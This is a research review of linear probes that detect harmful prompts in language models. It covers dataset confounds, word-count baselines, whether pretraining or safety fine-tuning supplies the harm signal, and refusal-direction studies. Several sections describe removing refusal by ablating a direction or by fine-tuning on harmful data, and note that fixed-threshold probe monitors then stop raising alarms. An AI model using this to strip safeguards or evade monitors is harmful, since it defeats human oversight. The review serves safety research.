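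*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) directly measures how well linear probes rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, using three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. David and Fomin work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. They leave one dataset at a time out of training, then test the probe on that dataset's malicious prompts and a shared pool of harmless ones. On Llama-3.1 8B, the AUROC for HarmBench is about 0.81, whereas the probes of Wang and colleagues catch 29% or 7.5% of HarmBench on a model of the same family and size. The comparison is loose because the training data differ, but it suggests that probes can keep much of their ranking ability on an unseen source. They do lose some of it, though. In earlier work by Fomin, which the paper cites, leaving out the test dataset lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.16.

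### Harm and source

A more serious problem is that each training set takes all its harmful prompts from one dataset and all its harmless ones from Alpaca. A classifier that learned to recognise Alpaca would do just as well on these sources as one that learned to recognise harm. The probes are near-perfect on familiar sources, so they flag almost no Alpaca prompts, but they flag 5% to 21% of Dolly prompts, which are just as harmless.

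Grammatical form could explain part of the failure. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would classify most of AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, the table is better evidence of how a badly chosen training set affects a probe than of what the models represent.

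The choice of the last layer matters less. Trained on BeaverTailsEval, probes on a middle layer catch 38% of AdvBench in Gemma-3 4B (34% at the last layer), 32% in Llama-3.1 8B (42%) and 46% in Qwen2.5 14B (43%). The comparison covered only three layers, so a better one may exist, but using the middle layer clearly doesn't solve the problem. Probes on the first layer already reach 94% to 98% on familiar sources. The network has done very little processing by then, which suggests that surface features are enough to tell the training datasets apart.

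Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network doesn't help much either, at least on Gemma-3 4B, where Wang and colleagues tested all three on prompts with the harmful content removed. Neither comparison addresses the two main objections, because the training sources and the method for setting the threshold are the same in both.

Probes on base models fail in the same way, catching 33%, 47% and 46% of AdvBench in the three families. The chat models are marginally better only in Gemma-3, although the paper makes this claim about chat models in general.

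### Word counts as a baseline

If a probe only reads wording, a classifier that sees nothing but words should do about as well. Wang and colleagues try this with naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods of sorting text. It scores a prompt by adding up evidence from each word:

score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) · log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)]

Here n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the prompt, and P(w | harmful) is the word's frequency in the harmful training prompts. Variants count pairs or triples of adjacent words. Accuracy ranges from 84% to 100% across pairs of datasets and is mostly above 95%, close to the probes' accuracy.

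Because word counts nearly solve these datasets, a probe's high score on them can't show that it uses anything more than word counts. The score doesn't prove that the probe relies on words either, since two classifiers can agree on almost every prompt while using different information. The comparison also covers only familiar sources, so it doesn't show whether word counts fail on HarmBench as the probes do.

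A better test needs prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the label. XSTest was designed for a similar purpose. It contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe contrasts that reuse the same alarming words. For example, a harmless prompt asks about killing a Python process, and its unsafe contrast asks about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trains probes on this set and tests them on a prompt type that was left out of training along with its contrast. It then applies the probes to OR-Bench, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation and 655 that failed it. The table gives AUROC on both datasets.

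| Classifier | XSTest, safe against unsafe | OR-Bench, alarming but safe against toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

All four are base models. The text-only classifier counts short sequences of characters, which worked better than counting whole words (0.679 on XSTest). The probes clearly beat it on XSTest, by 0.15 to 0.20, so they cannot be detecting only keywords there. On OR-Bench the margin ranges from 0.03 to 0.20, and the confidence intervals overlap for Llama-3.1 8B.

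Outperforming a word-count classifier doesn't show that a probe reads harm. A word-count classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about words it hasn't seen, whereas the network learned in pretraining that "stab" and "strangle" are related. A probe can use that relation without assessing the request as a whole. In XSTest, the same alarming verbs appear in both harmful and safe prompts, so to separate them a probe must at least detect what the verb applies to. That accounts for much of the difference between a harmful request and a safe one, though perhaps not all of it.

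### Harmful phrasing with harmless content

Wang and colleagues also test the reverse case, keeping the phrasing and removing the harm. They ask GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt with innocent ones while preserving grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless class, flag between 63% and 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful.

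Next, GPT-4o paraphrases the cleaned prompts, changing their phrasing but keeping their innocent meaning. On three models, the probes flag 64% to 79% of the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts but only 0% to 17% of the paraphrases. Neither version is meant to contain anything harmful, so the difference comes from phrasing. This is the paper's most persuasive evidence that wording strongly affects these probes.

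The probes may still respond to harm as well as wording. For example, a probe's score might rise by 3 for AdvBench-like phrasing and by another 2 for harmful content. Alpaca prompts would then score 0 and the original harmful prompts 5, and training would put the threshold halfway between, at 2.5. The cleaned prompts would score 3, so the probe would flag all of them. But every original prompt would score higher than every cleaned one, giving an AUROC of 1 between the two sets. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this probe from one that ignores harm. Comparing the scores of the original and cleaned prompts would, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

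They do plot the activations, and the original and cleaned prompts fall in the same cluster. But the plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, and activations could easily vary less along a harmfulness direction. In the survey, for example, Llorente-Saguer found that the mean-difference direction lies about 82° from the direction of greatest variation among harmless prompts.

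The paraphrase experiment lacks a further control because Wang and colleagues paraphrase only the cleaned prompts, not the harmful ones. If the probes also stopped flagging harmful prompts once they were paraphrased, phrasing would explain nearly everything, but if they kept flagging them, the probes would have to be picking up content too. The cleaned prompts may also read oddly, since the researchers tell GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements and give "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money".

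When Wang and colleagues ask the three chat models whether a prompt is harmful, the models label at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. This test doesn't use a classifier fitted to these datasets, so the answers can't rest on a source difference learned from a probe's training labels. The models can evidently identify these requests as harmful, even if a probe on the last token of the plain request fails to.

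Asking a model to classify a request may change what the last token's representation contains. David and Fomin append a short instruction to classify the request and apply the probe at the end of the instruction. On Llama-3.1 8B, this raises the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets is smaller: 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma-4 12B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5 9B, whose score was already near the maximum. On Llama and Gemma, telling the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B works about as well as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe reads harmfulness. But their result means that a poor score for a probe on the request alone is weak evidence about what the model represents.

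### False alarms on XSTest

Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on the harmless half of XSTest. This seems to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's survey, where the average AUROC for separating harmful prompts from the same harmless half was 0.975 or more.

The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. In the example above, the XSTest prompts could all score 3, like a cleaned prompt. The probe would flag them all, because 3 is over the threshold, but every harmful prompt would still score higher. The probe would then have a false-alarm rate of 100% and an AUROC of 1 on the same prompts.

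This can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest was easier than Alpaca in the survey. With Llorente-Saguer's directions, a threshold that doesn't flag Alpaca prompts would probably not flag most XSTest prompts either. The probes must also differ, and the form of the training prompts may again be the reason. A probe that learned from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions to treat questions as harmful would flag the many questions in XSTest. The survey's training prompts are mostly instructions in both classes, so a probe wouldn't learn that rule from them. This remains a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't state which training sets they used for the XSTest result.

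The survey's figure also comes from comparing XSTest's harmless prompts with harmful prompts from other datasets, rather than with XSTest's own unsafe contrasts, so the prompts are not matched. The probes tested on those contrasts scored 0.88 to 0.93, but on models at least five times as large as any in the main survey.

### How the harmless prompts change the answer

A harmfulness score depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison, and the choice of those prompts can matter more than the choice of model. The base-model probes trained on XSTest flag 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions and 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. A developer who tested only on Alpaca would think false alarms were rare, even though about a third of innocent questions about sensitive subjects would trigger one.

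Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, provide a more extreme case. They use no trained probe. At each token they take an intermediate activation, apply the model's output matrix to it early to get a probability p(v) for every possible next token v, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

which is high when the model is uncertain what comes next. Their main score is the fraction of steps along the prompt at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is downward in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and upward in Gemma 7B.

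When the harmless prompts come from two general collections, the average AUROC is 0.941, 0.941 and 0.759 on the three models. Replacing only the harmless prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which deliberately resemble harmful requests, lowers it to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. These values are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tend to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their signal captures how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Their signal is an entropy trend, and a linear probe might lose much less, but even the two models that started at 0.941 fell below 0.5.

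Some of the harmless labels are debatable. One prompt labelled harmless asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, which sounds a lot like phishing. People disagree more about the labels as harmless prompts get closer to harmful ones, so some of the drop in AUROC may come from the labels rather than the detector. OR-Bench has a similar weakness because its labels come from automated judgements about what counts as safe.

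*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) probes four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for content about self-harm. The best layer gives an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on one dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.82 on another. The harmless posts in the second dataset are subtler because they use figurative language. Many of the self-harm posts that the probes miss also use it, so the gap isn't due to the harmless posts alone. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, scores lowest on both datasets, but Llama-3.2 3B does no better than Llama-3.2 1B on the harder one.

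Changing the harmful side matters as well, and disguising a harmful request generally makes it harder to separate from harmless ones.

### What a fair test needs

Minimal pairs deal with most of these problems. The two prompts in a pair have the same source, the same grammar and nearly the same length, so a probe can't use these to predict the label. It can still use the words that decide whether a prompt is harmful. If "bomb" appears only in harmful prompts and "bread" only in harmless ones, a probe can memorise the two words, so the test set has to use different deciding words from the training set. Writing each pair both as an instruction and as a plain statement would also help experimenters measure how much of a probe's score comes from harmful content and how much from the text being a request.

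Researchers should train and test a word-count classifier on the same prompts as the probe and report the margin between them. Llorente-Saguer's survey includes a punctuation rule and a perplexity baseline but no word counts, so we don't know how much of the average AUROC of 0.98 for models of around 1 billion parameters word counts alone would give. Activations from a network near initialisation are another useful baseline, because harmful and harmless prompts may be partly separable before the network has learned anything.

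Held-out sources are needed for both harmful and harmless prompts. The survey has them, but its training prompts for each class come from a single source. Training on several sources per class would make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising where a prompt came from.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose the threshold before seeing the test data, state it, and report its error rates alongside AUROC. The experimenter should report the false-alarm rate separately for ordinary prompts and for harmless prompts that sound alarming. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

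## Where the signal comes from: pretraining or safety fine-tuning

The probes that beat word counts on XSTest ran on base models, so pretraining must supply some of what they detect. It is less clear how much safety fine-tuning adds.

Safety fine-tuning may create the representation of harm. If so, base models should separate harmful from harmless requests little better than word counts do, and the signal should jump when fine-tuning begins. Later training that removes refusal might well remove the signal too. Alternatively, pretraining may build the representation, and safety fine-tuning may mostly connect it to refusal and perhaps sharpen it. In that case, the signal should grow during pretraining and change only modestly afterwards, and a model could stop refusing but keep the signal. A direction taken from a base model should also be able to influence refusals in the chat model made from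 it.

### From random weights to a chat model

Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training, including one from before the first update, when all the weights are random. At each of 39 checkpoints, one can fit a mean-difference direction to prompts from Alpaca and BeaverTails (a dataset with harm labels) and use it to score held-out prompts from the same two sources. At layer 15, AUROC is already about 0.9 close to initialisation and stays high throughout training.

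A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so a score this high must come from the text. The likely source is single telltale words. The untrained network gives each token w its own random vector e(w). Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation for a prompt is the average of its tokens' vectors:

x = Σ f(w) e(w)

where f(w) is the share of the prompt's tokens that are w. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If they also have length one, the prompt's score along the mean difference is roughly

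x·(μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) ≈ Σ f(w) [F(w | harmful) − F(w | harmless)]

where F is the average share of w in each class. A prompt scores high if it contains words that are more common in the harmful class. The mean-difference direction of an untrained network is therefore roughly a word-count classifier. Fitting it to randomly swapped labels gives an average AUROC of 0.51 over 20 runs, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce the high score by itself.

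Changing the vocabulary of the test prompts but not their meaning lowers AUROC at early checkpoints to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories of harm. For violence and privacy, AUROC stays near 1 even with random weights, so the rewritten prompts must still contain some cue that doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

A better test uses prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench that Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite to remove the harmful content while keeping the grammar. Wang and colleagues did not report how well a direction ranks the original prompts against the cleaned ones, but this has been measured on a different model. Directions fitted on BeaverTails and Alpaca rank them at close to chance when the weights are random, and they improve over pretraining. If paraphrases of the cleaned prompts are used as the harmless class, the early scores are high again, because only the harmless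 prompts have been reworded and the direction can separate the two classes by form.

The improvement on the cleaned prompts is good evidence that pretraining teaches the network something relevant to harm. As with the XSTest probes, though, it may only teach the network which words are related.

Steering tests whether these directions affect refusal. The finished Instruct model refuses about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Adding directions from the earliest checkpoints tends to make its output incoherent, and even when scaled down to a suitable size, they don't reliably control refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards (the first stage of pretraining has at least 900,000 steps) raise the refusal rate predictably at small strengths. Those from after fine-tuning are far more effective. Subtracting a direction lowers refusal only modestly.

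These results show that refusal in the finished model responds to a direction that existed long before the model was trained to refuse, as the connection reading predicts. They don't show that the base model would refuse anything, because the steered model was always the Instruct model. The largest change in the direction between neighbouring checkpoints comes at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example replies. Most of that change persists to the end of training, which gives the creation reading some support too. But the number of training steps between these two checkpoints is unknown, so the change may look abrupt only because they are far apart.

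### Base models and their aligned versions

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their aligned versions, which have gone through instruction and safety training. It uses 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, because word frequencies alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction got the same figure on held-out prompts from those two datasets. This weakens one of the survey's main findings, that base and instruct models detect harm about equally well. If words are enough to separate much of the test set, both kinds of model would score alike even if fine-tuning had greatly improved the representation of harm.

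On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, a word-frequency classifier gets an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. The probes are logistic regressions on the last token at four depths, tested on held-out prompts within each model. The table gives the AUROC range over the four depths and the average probe error calculated from the same results.

| Model | Base AUROC | Aligned AUROC | Base error | Aligned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
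| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 | 0.068 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 | 0.061 | 0.032 |

Every base-model result is at least 0.061 above the best word-frequency score, which is hard to explain if safety fine-tuning creates the representation. The aligned model scores 0.026 to 0.043 higher than its base at every depth. Lee and colleagues emphasise how close the two models are and attribute the separability to pretraining. But the error falls from about 0.16 for word frequencies to about 0.065 for probes on the base model and about 0.033 for probes on the aligned model, so the later training reduces error by less than pretraining does but still halves what remains.

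Some of that contribution may come from the test itself. Both versions receive the aligned model's chat template so that their input tokens are identical, but the base model never learned what the template's markers mean. The representation at its last token may therefore capture less of the request than it would in a familiar format. The survey avoided this problem by using bare text and found no consistent gain from base to instruct, although its prompts were so easy that it might have missed one. Neither comparison shows that safety training in particular sharpened the signal, because the aligned models also had instruction training.

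### A probe that still ranks prompts but misclassifies them

If safety training mainly connects harm to refusal, further training should be able to break the connection without erasing the representation of harm. Lee and colleagues trained six aligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful examples, which cut refusal on AdvBench from over 90% to at most 6%. They fitted probes to each model's activations before this training, then applied them to the changed model without refitting.

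Six models, four depths and three training runs give 72 results. The probes still rank most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.750 to 0.995 and exceeding the word-frequency reference in 67 results. But many no longer classify prompts usefully at their old threshold, where accuracy is at most 60% in 49 of the 72 results and guessing would give 50%.

A shift of all the scores can produce this. Suppose the extra training moves every activation by the same vector v. The score of a prompt becomes

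s(x + v) = w·(x + v) + b = s(x) + w·v

so every score changes by the same amount, w·v. AUROC depends only on differences between scores, and the added term cancels out of them. For example, if harmless prompts originally score −2 and harmful ones 2, a threshold at 0 classifies all of them correctly. If w·v is −5, the scores become −7 and −3. AUROC remains 1, but the probe now calls everything harmless and is right half the time on a balanced test.

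The measured scores fit this account. Accuracy falls as the average score moves further from its old value, with a rank correlation of −0.80. On a test with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, where labeling every prompt harmless gives 33% accuracy, accuracy is between 33% and 39% for several models at some depths. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore stop raising alarms on models that have stopped refusing. AUROC also falls in some cases, partly because real activations don't all move by the same vector.

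A developer could move the threshold without new harmful examples by running harmless prompts through the changed model and choosing a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. In four of the models, this gives accuracies of 45% to 97% on the mixed test. It often improves accuracy, but in some cases, including one layer of Qwen2.5 14B, it lowers it.

The main test reuses the 400 prompts that the probes were fitted on, re-encoded by the changed model, which is a weakness. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B with separate prompts for fitting, setting the threshold and testing. The probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word frequencies, so at the lower end it had almost no advantage. Adjusting the threshold raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713.

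Training can also rotate the harmfulness direction. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), further training on harmful data rotated harmfulness-related directions by 54° on average and cut the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence that preserved much of the refusal, the directions rotated by only 20°. A probe may still work after such a rotation, as it did in the transfer between Gemma-3's base and chat models.

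The base models' scores are better evidence of whether the signal came from pretraining than the signal's survival after refusal is lost. Safety fine-tuning could have created the signal, and the later training could have left it in place. The signal's survival does show that a model can keep the information and stop acting on it, which agrees with the fine-tuning test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

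### Using a probe to train the model

If a model has a harmfulness signal but its behaviour doesn't depend on it, perhaps training can connect the two directly. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests this on instruct models whose refusal mechanism had been removed or had never existed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment with the same set-up in more detail. That experiment uses Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and a variant of Llama 3 8B with refusal removed.

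The probes read the model's replies rather than the requests. The experimenters fit them to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. The model then writes its own replies, and its weights change to reduce

L = average over reply tokens of max(0, 1 + s(h))

where h is the activation at a token and s(h) is the probe's score, positive for harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary instructions. There are no examples of refusals in the training, so any change in behaviour has to come from the probe.

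With a frozen probe, the loss falls to zero but the model still gives harmful help. Its score on StrongREJECT, an automated measure of how much usable harmful content a reply contains, stays above 0.40. The cause is again that the scores of harmful and harmless replies both shift towards the probe's harmless side, though a freshly fitted probe can still separate them. The loss doesn't require harmless replies to keep their original scores, so shifting all replies is an easy way to reduce it.

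The experimenters prevent this with adaptive probes, which they refit after each update to the model. If all the activations shift, the refitted threshold shifts with them and the loss rises again. The model can keep the loss low by writing text that the current probe scores as harmless. Training with adaptive probes substantially reduces harmful replies, whether each refit starts from the probe's previous weights or from scratch. The probes rotate by up to about 90° during training as they follow the activations.

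Afterwards, the model writes differently, but a new linear probe can still distinguish harmful from harmless text. With continuously updated probes, its AUROC on held-out replies is 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the refusal-removed Llama.

Explicit refusals make up at most 1% of the selected models' replies to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama says that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies look like compliance but contain nothing usable, and many are broken text, especially from Mistral. The loss penalises harmful content but doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

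This makes it plausible that safety fine-tuning works largely by connecting an existing signal to behaviour. It also suggests that the connection alone doesn't determine how the model declines, and that the model must learn this from examples of refusals or something else in its training. Mistral provides better evidence that the signal predates safety training, because the Llama variant had been through safety training before its refusal direction was removed. However, neither is a base model, and training through a probe may work quite differently from ordinary safety fine-tuning.

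### What fine-tuning adds to refusal

The evidence that fine-tuning creates the signal is stronger for refusal itself. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) follows OLMo-2 1B, which is close in size to the models in the survey, through its released checkpoints. The base model refuses few of the 60 AdvBench prompts used, and ablating its mean-difference direction barely changes this. After SFT, the model refuses nearly all of them, and ablation reduces refusal. Ablation has a larger effect after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

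The way developers write refusals partly explains where this direction comes from. Suppose every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, r, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". To make r more likely, a training step would ideally move the last layer's activation along

u(r) − Σ p(v) u(v)

where u(v) is the output vector for token v and p(v) is the probability that the model currently gives it. The first term is the same for every harmful prompt, so all their activations tend to move in a similar direction. The changes that Labunets measured at layer 7, when training towards refusals, had a leading axis with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to the refusal direction, a substantial but incomplete match.

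Labunets also trained the chat model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, and ablating one direction again reduced refusal, though by less when the training refusals had more varied opening words. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to refuse questions on a topic unrelated to harm. This is easier to understand if fine-tuning connects refusal to categories the model already distinguishes.

However, some base models already refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the chat model's refusal direction also works in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. This does not necessarily conflict with the OLMo-2 result, because Labunets tested a direction computed from the base model's own activations, and the pretraining data differ. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found substantial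 refusal rates in Qwen base models and suggests that their pretraining data may have included examples of aligned behaviour. A base model trained on such examples is not a clean baseline for measuring the effects of safety training.

A base model that rarely starts a refusal may still finish one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) shows that base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma give fewer harmful replies when the reply already begins with a refusal phrase. It also finds that aligned and unaligned models differ mostly in their predictions for the first few tokens of the reply. Much of what a model learns in safety fine-tuning may therefore be when to start a refusal.

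### Which reading fits better

The connection reading fits the evidence on detection better, provided that it includes sharpening. Creation alone cannot explain why base models clearly beat word frequencies, or why a pretraining direction can steer refusals in the finished Olmo 3. Connection without sharpening does not easily explain why probe error halves after fine-tuning, or why directions taken after fine-tuning steer much more strongly. Creation better describes the refusal direction in OLMo-2 1B, though not in every base model.

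Pretraining may also affect how well later training can make the connection. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ only in the last stretch of their pretraining data. They refuse at similar rates after SFT but diverge under the same DPO training, and the version labelled "safety" refuses harmful requests most consistently.

The strongest evidence for a deeper change comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which concludes that alignment training "restructures the internal encoding of harmfulness". When both models were allowed the same small loss of general ability, its intervention reduced harmful output by 92% in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct but by only 48% in the base model. The parts of the network that produce harmful text thus seem easier to isolate after alignment. This result concerns only the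 generation of harmful text, and a model could reorganise how it generates such text while its recognition of harmful requests changes little.

A cleaner experiment would instruction-tune two copies of the same base model, one with refusal examples and one without, and then probe both on minimal pairs. If they scored equally well, the sharpening would come from learning to follow instructions. If only the copy trained to refuse improved, the sharpening would come from safety fine-tuning.

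## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models

A model can carry a clear harmfulness signal without using it. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested whether thirteen open chat models used such a signal. They computed mean-difference directions from harmful and harmless instructions, and in each model they found one direction that affected refusal in both ways they tested. Ablating it made the model answer harmful requests that it normally refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests that it normally answered. Most later claims that a single direction controls refusal go back to this paper.

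### What removal and addition test

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal by checking whether a model still refuses without it. Adding the direction to harmless requests tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal or whether refusal needs something else as well.

Ablation and addition each have a weakness that the other test partly covers. Ablation might stop refusals only because it damages the model, but damage would not explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse a recipe request. Adding a direction might produce refusals merely by making apologetic words more likely, even if refusals normally depend on something else. In that case, ablating the direction would leave many refusals in place.

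A random direction is a useful control for both tests. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) describes a small, informal reproduction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the mean-difference direction lowered refusal on new harmful prompts, while ablating a random direction of matched length did not. Adding the mean-difference direction raised refusal of harmless prompts.

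Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token but added it at only one layer. Later layers keep writing to the residual stream, so if they had ablated the direction at only one layer, a later layer could have put it back. The model could then have still refused even if refusal depended on the direction.

### Thirteen models, but no clean test of size

The thirteen models range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Two have about 2 billion (Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B), and five have 6 to 8 billion (Yi 6B, Qwen 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). Three have 13 to 34 billion (Llama 2 13B, Qwen 14B and Yi 34B), and three have about 70 billion (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B).

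Both interventions worked across this range, so a controllable refusal direction is not limited to small models. Size may still matter, though. The design could have revealed a collapse of the effect in large models, but it was poorly suited to finding a gradual trend because Qwen has only four sizes, Llama 2 has three, and the other families have two each. Comparisons across families mix size with differences in training data and in how the developers taught refusal.

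The search for a direction also gets easier as models grow, because Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from candidates at different layers and token positions, and deeper models offer more candidates. Adding a direction tuned to each model doesn't show whether larger models need stronger steering. Steering experiments on three sizes of Llama 2 address that question more directly.

Side effects are easier to compare across model sizes. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation barely lowered scores on general benchmarks, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated this measurement on newer models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They compared the mean-difference direction with one found by an optimiser that sought the desired effects on refusal while penalising changes to harmless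 answers. The table shows TruthfulQA scores in order of model size.

| Chat model | No intervention | Mean difference ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

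Ablating the mean difference lowers scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, and the loss depends more on model family than on size. Gemma 2 loses about 8 points at both 2 and 9 billion parameters. Within Qwen2.5, the loss rises from 3.6 points in the smallest model to 7.5 in the largest, but the largest, at 14 billion parameters, also started with the highest score. Ablating the optimised direction instead makes the loss about 40% smaller on average. Ablating the mean difference therefore removes more than is needed to suppress refusal, as one would expect if that direction mixes refusal with other differences between the two sets of prompts.

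### Does anything besides the score matter?

Passing both tests doesn't show that refusal depends only on the score along this direction. If refusal did depend only on that score, two requests with the same score would be equally likely to be refused, even if only one was harmful. Plain addition can't test this because it leaves the gap between harmful and harmless requests unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests scored 7 on average and harmless ones 2, so adding 5 along the direction takes a typical harmless request to 7 but a typical harmful one to 12.

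The affine method of Marshall and colleagues sets the score instead of shifting it. It first applies the corrected ablation described earlier, which gives every request the typical harmless score, and then adds α times the difference between the two class averages. "Affine" means linear plus a constant, and the constant here is the typical harmless score. In the example, every request ends up with a score of 2 + 5α, which is the typical harmless score of 2 when α is 0 and the typical harmful score of 7 when α is 1. If a model's refusals depended only on this score, it would answer every request when α is 0 and refuse every request when α is 1.

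At a given α, Llama 3 8B's refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless prompts are close, and much closer than under plain addition, but they don't fully coincide. Control is nearly complete only at α = −0.5 and 1.5, which in the example would mean scores of −0.5 and 9.5. The score therefore has to be somewhat exaggerated before the original request stops affecting whether the model refuses.

One possible reason is that Marshall and colleagues intervene at a single layer. The rest of the activation still contains information about the request, and later layers may use it to represent the request as harmful again. Marshall and colleagues suggest two other reasons, a poorly estimated direction or incomplete erasure of the concept. A more thorough linear erasure method did not help in their preliminary tests and often made control worse.

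Marshall and colleagues applied the affine method to ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and controlled refusal more consistently than with addition alone, although in some models no method gave full control. This supports a modified version of the original claim, in which the score along one direction largely determines refusal but has to be measured from a typical harmless request rather than from zero. The results don't show a trend with model size, partly because the layer for each model was chosen by inspecting the results.

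### Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters

The smallest of the thirteen models has 1.8 billion parameters, more than any of the twelve in Llorente-Saguer's main survey. One person's replication, published on a personal website without peer review, covers seven chat models from 1 to 8 billion parameters. It ablates a single mean-difference direction while the model runs. Another language model then rates the replies to 100 harmful prompts for compliance, giving each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table, from *Refusal Structure Across Models*, gives the highest average score for each model.

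| Chat model | Peak compliance |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | about 15% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | about 39% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | about 80% |

These results are hard to fit to any simple trend with model size. Refusal appears far more concentrated in one direction in Qwen 1.8B than in the larger Llama-3.2 3B, but also far more concentrated in Llama-3.1 8B than in the smaller Llama-3.2 1B. Based on the three Llama models alone, concentration might appear somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the two smaller models come from a later release than the largest, so they may differ in training as well as size.

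In Labunets's results, ablating one direction clearly reduced refusal in OLMo-2 1B, which is also evidence against a size threshold. Whether ablating one direction is enough to reduce refusal seems to depend more on a model's training than on its parameter count.

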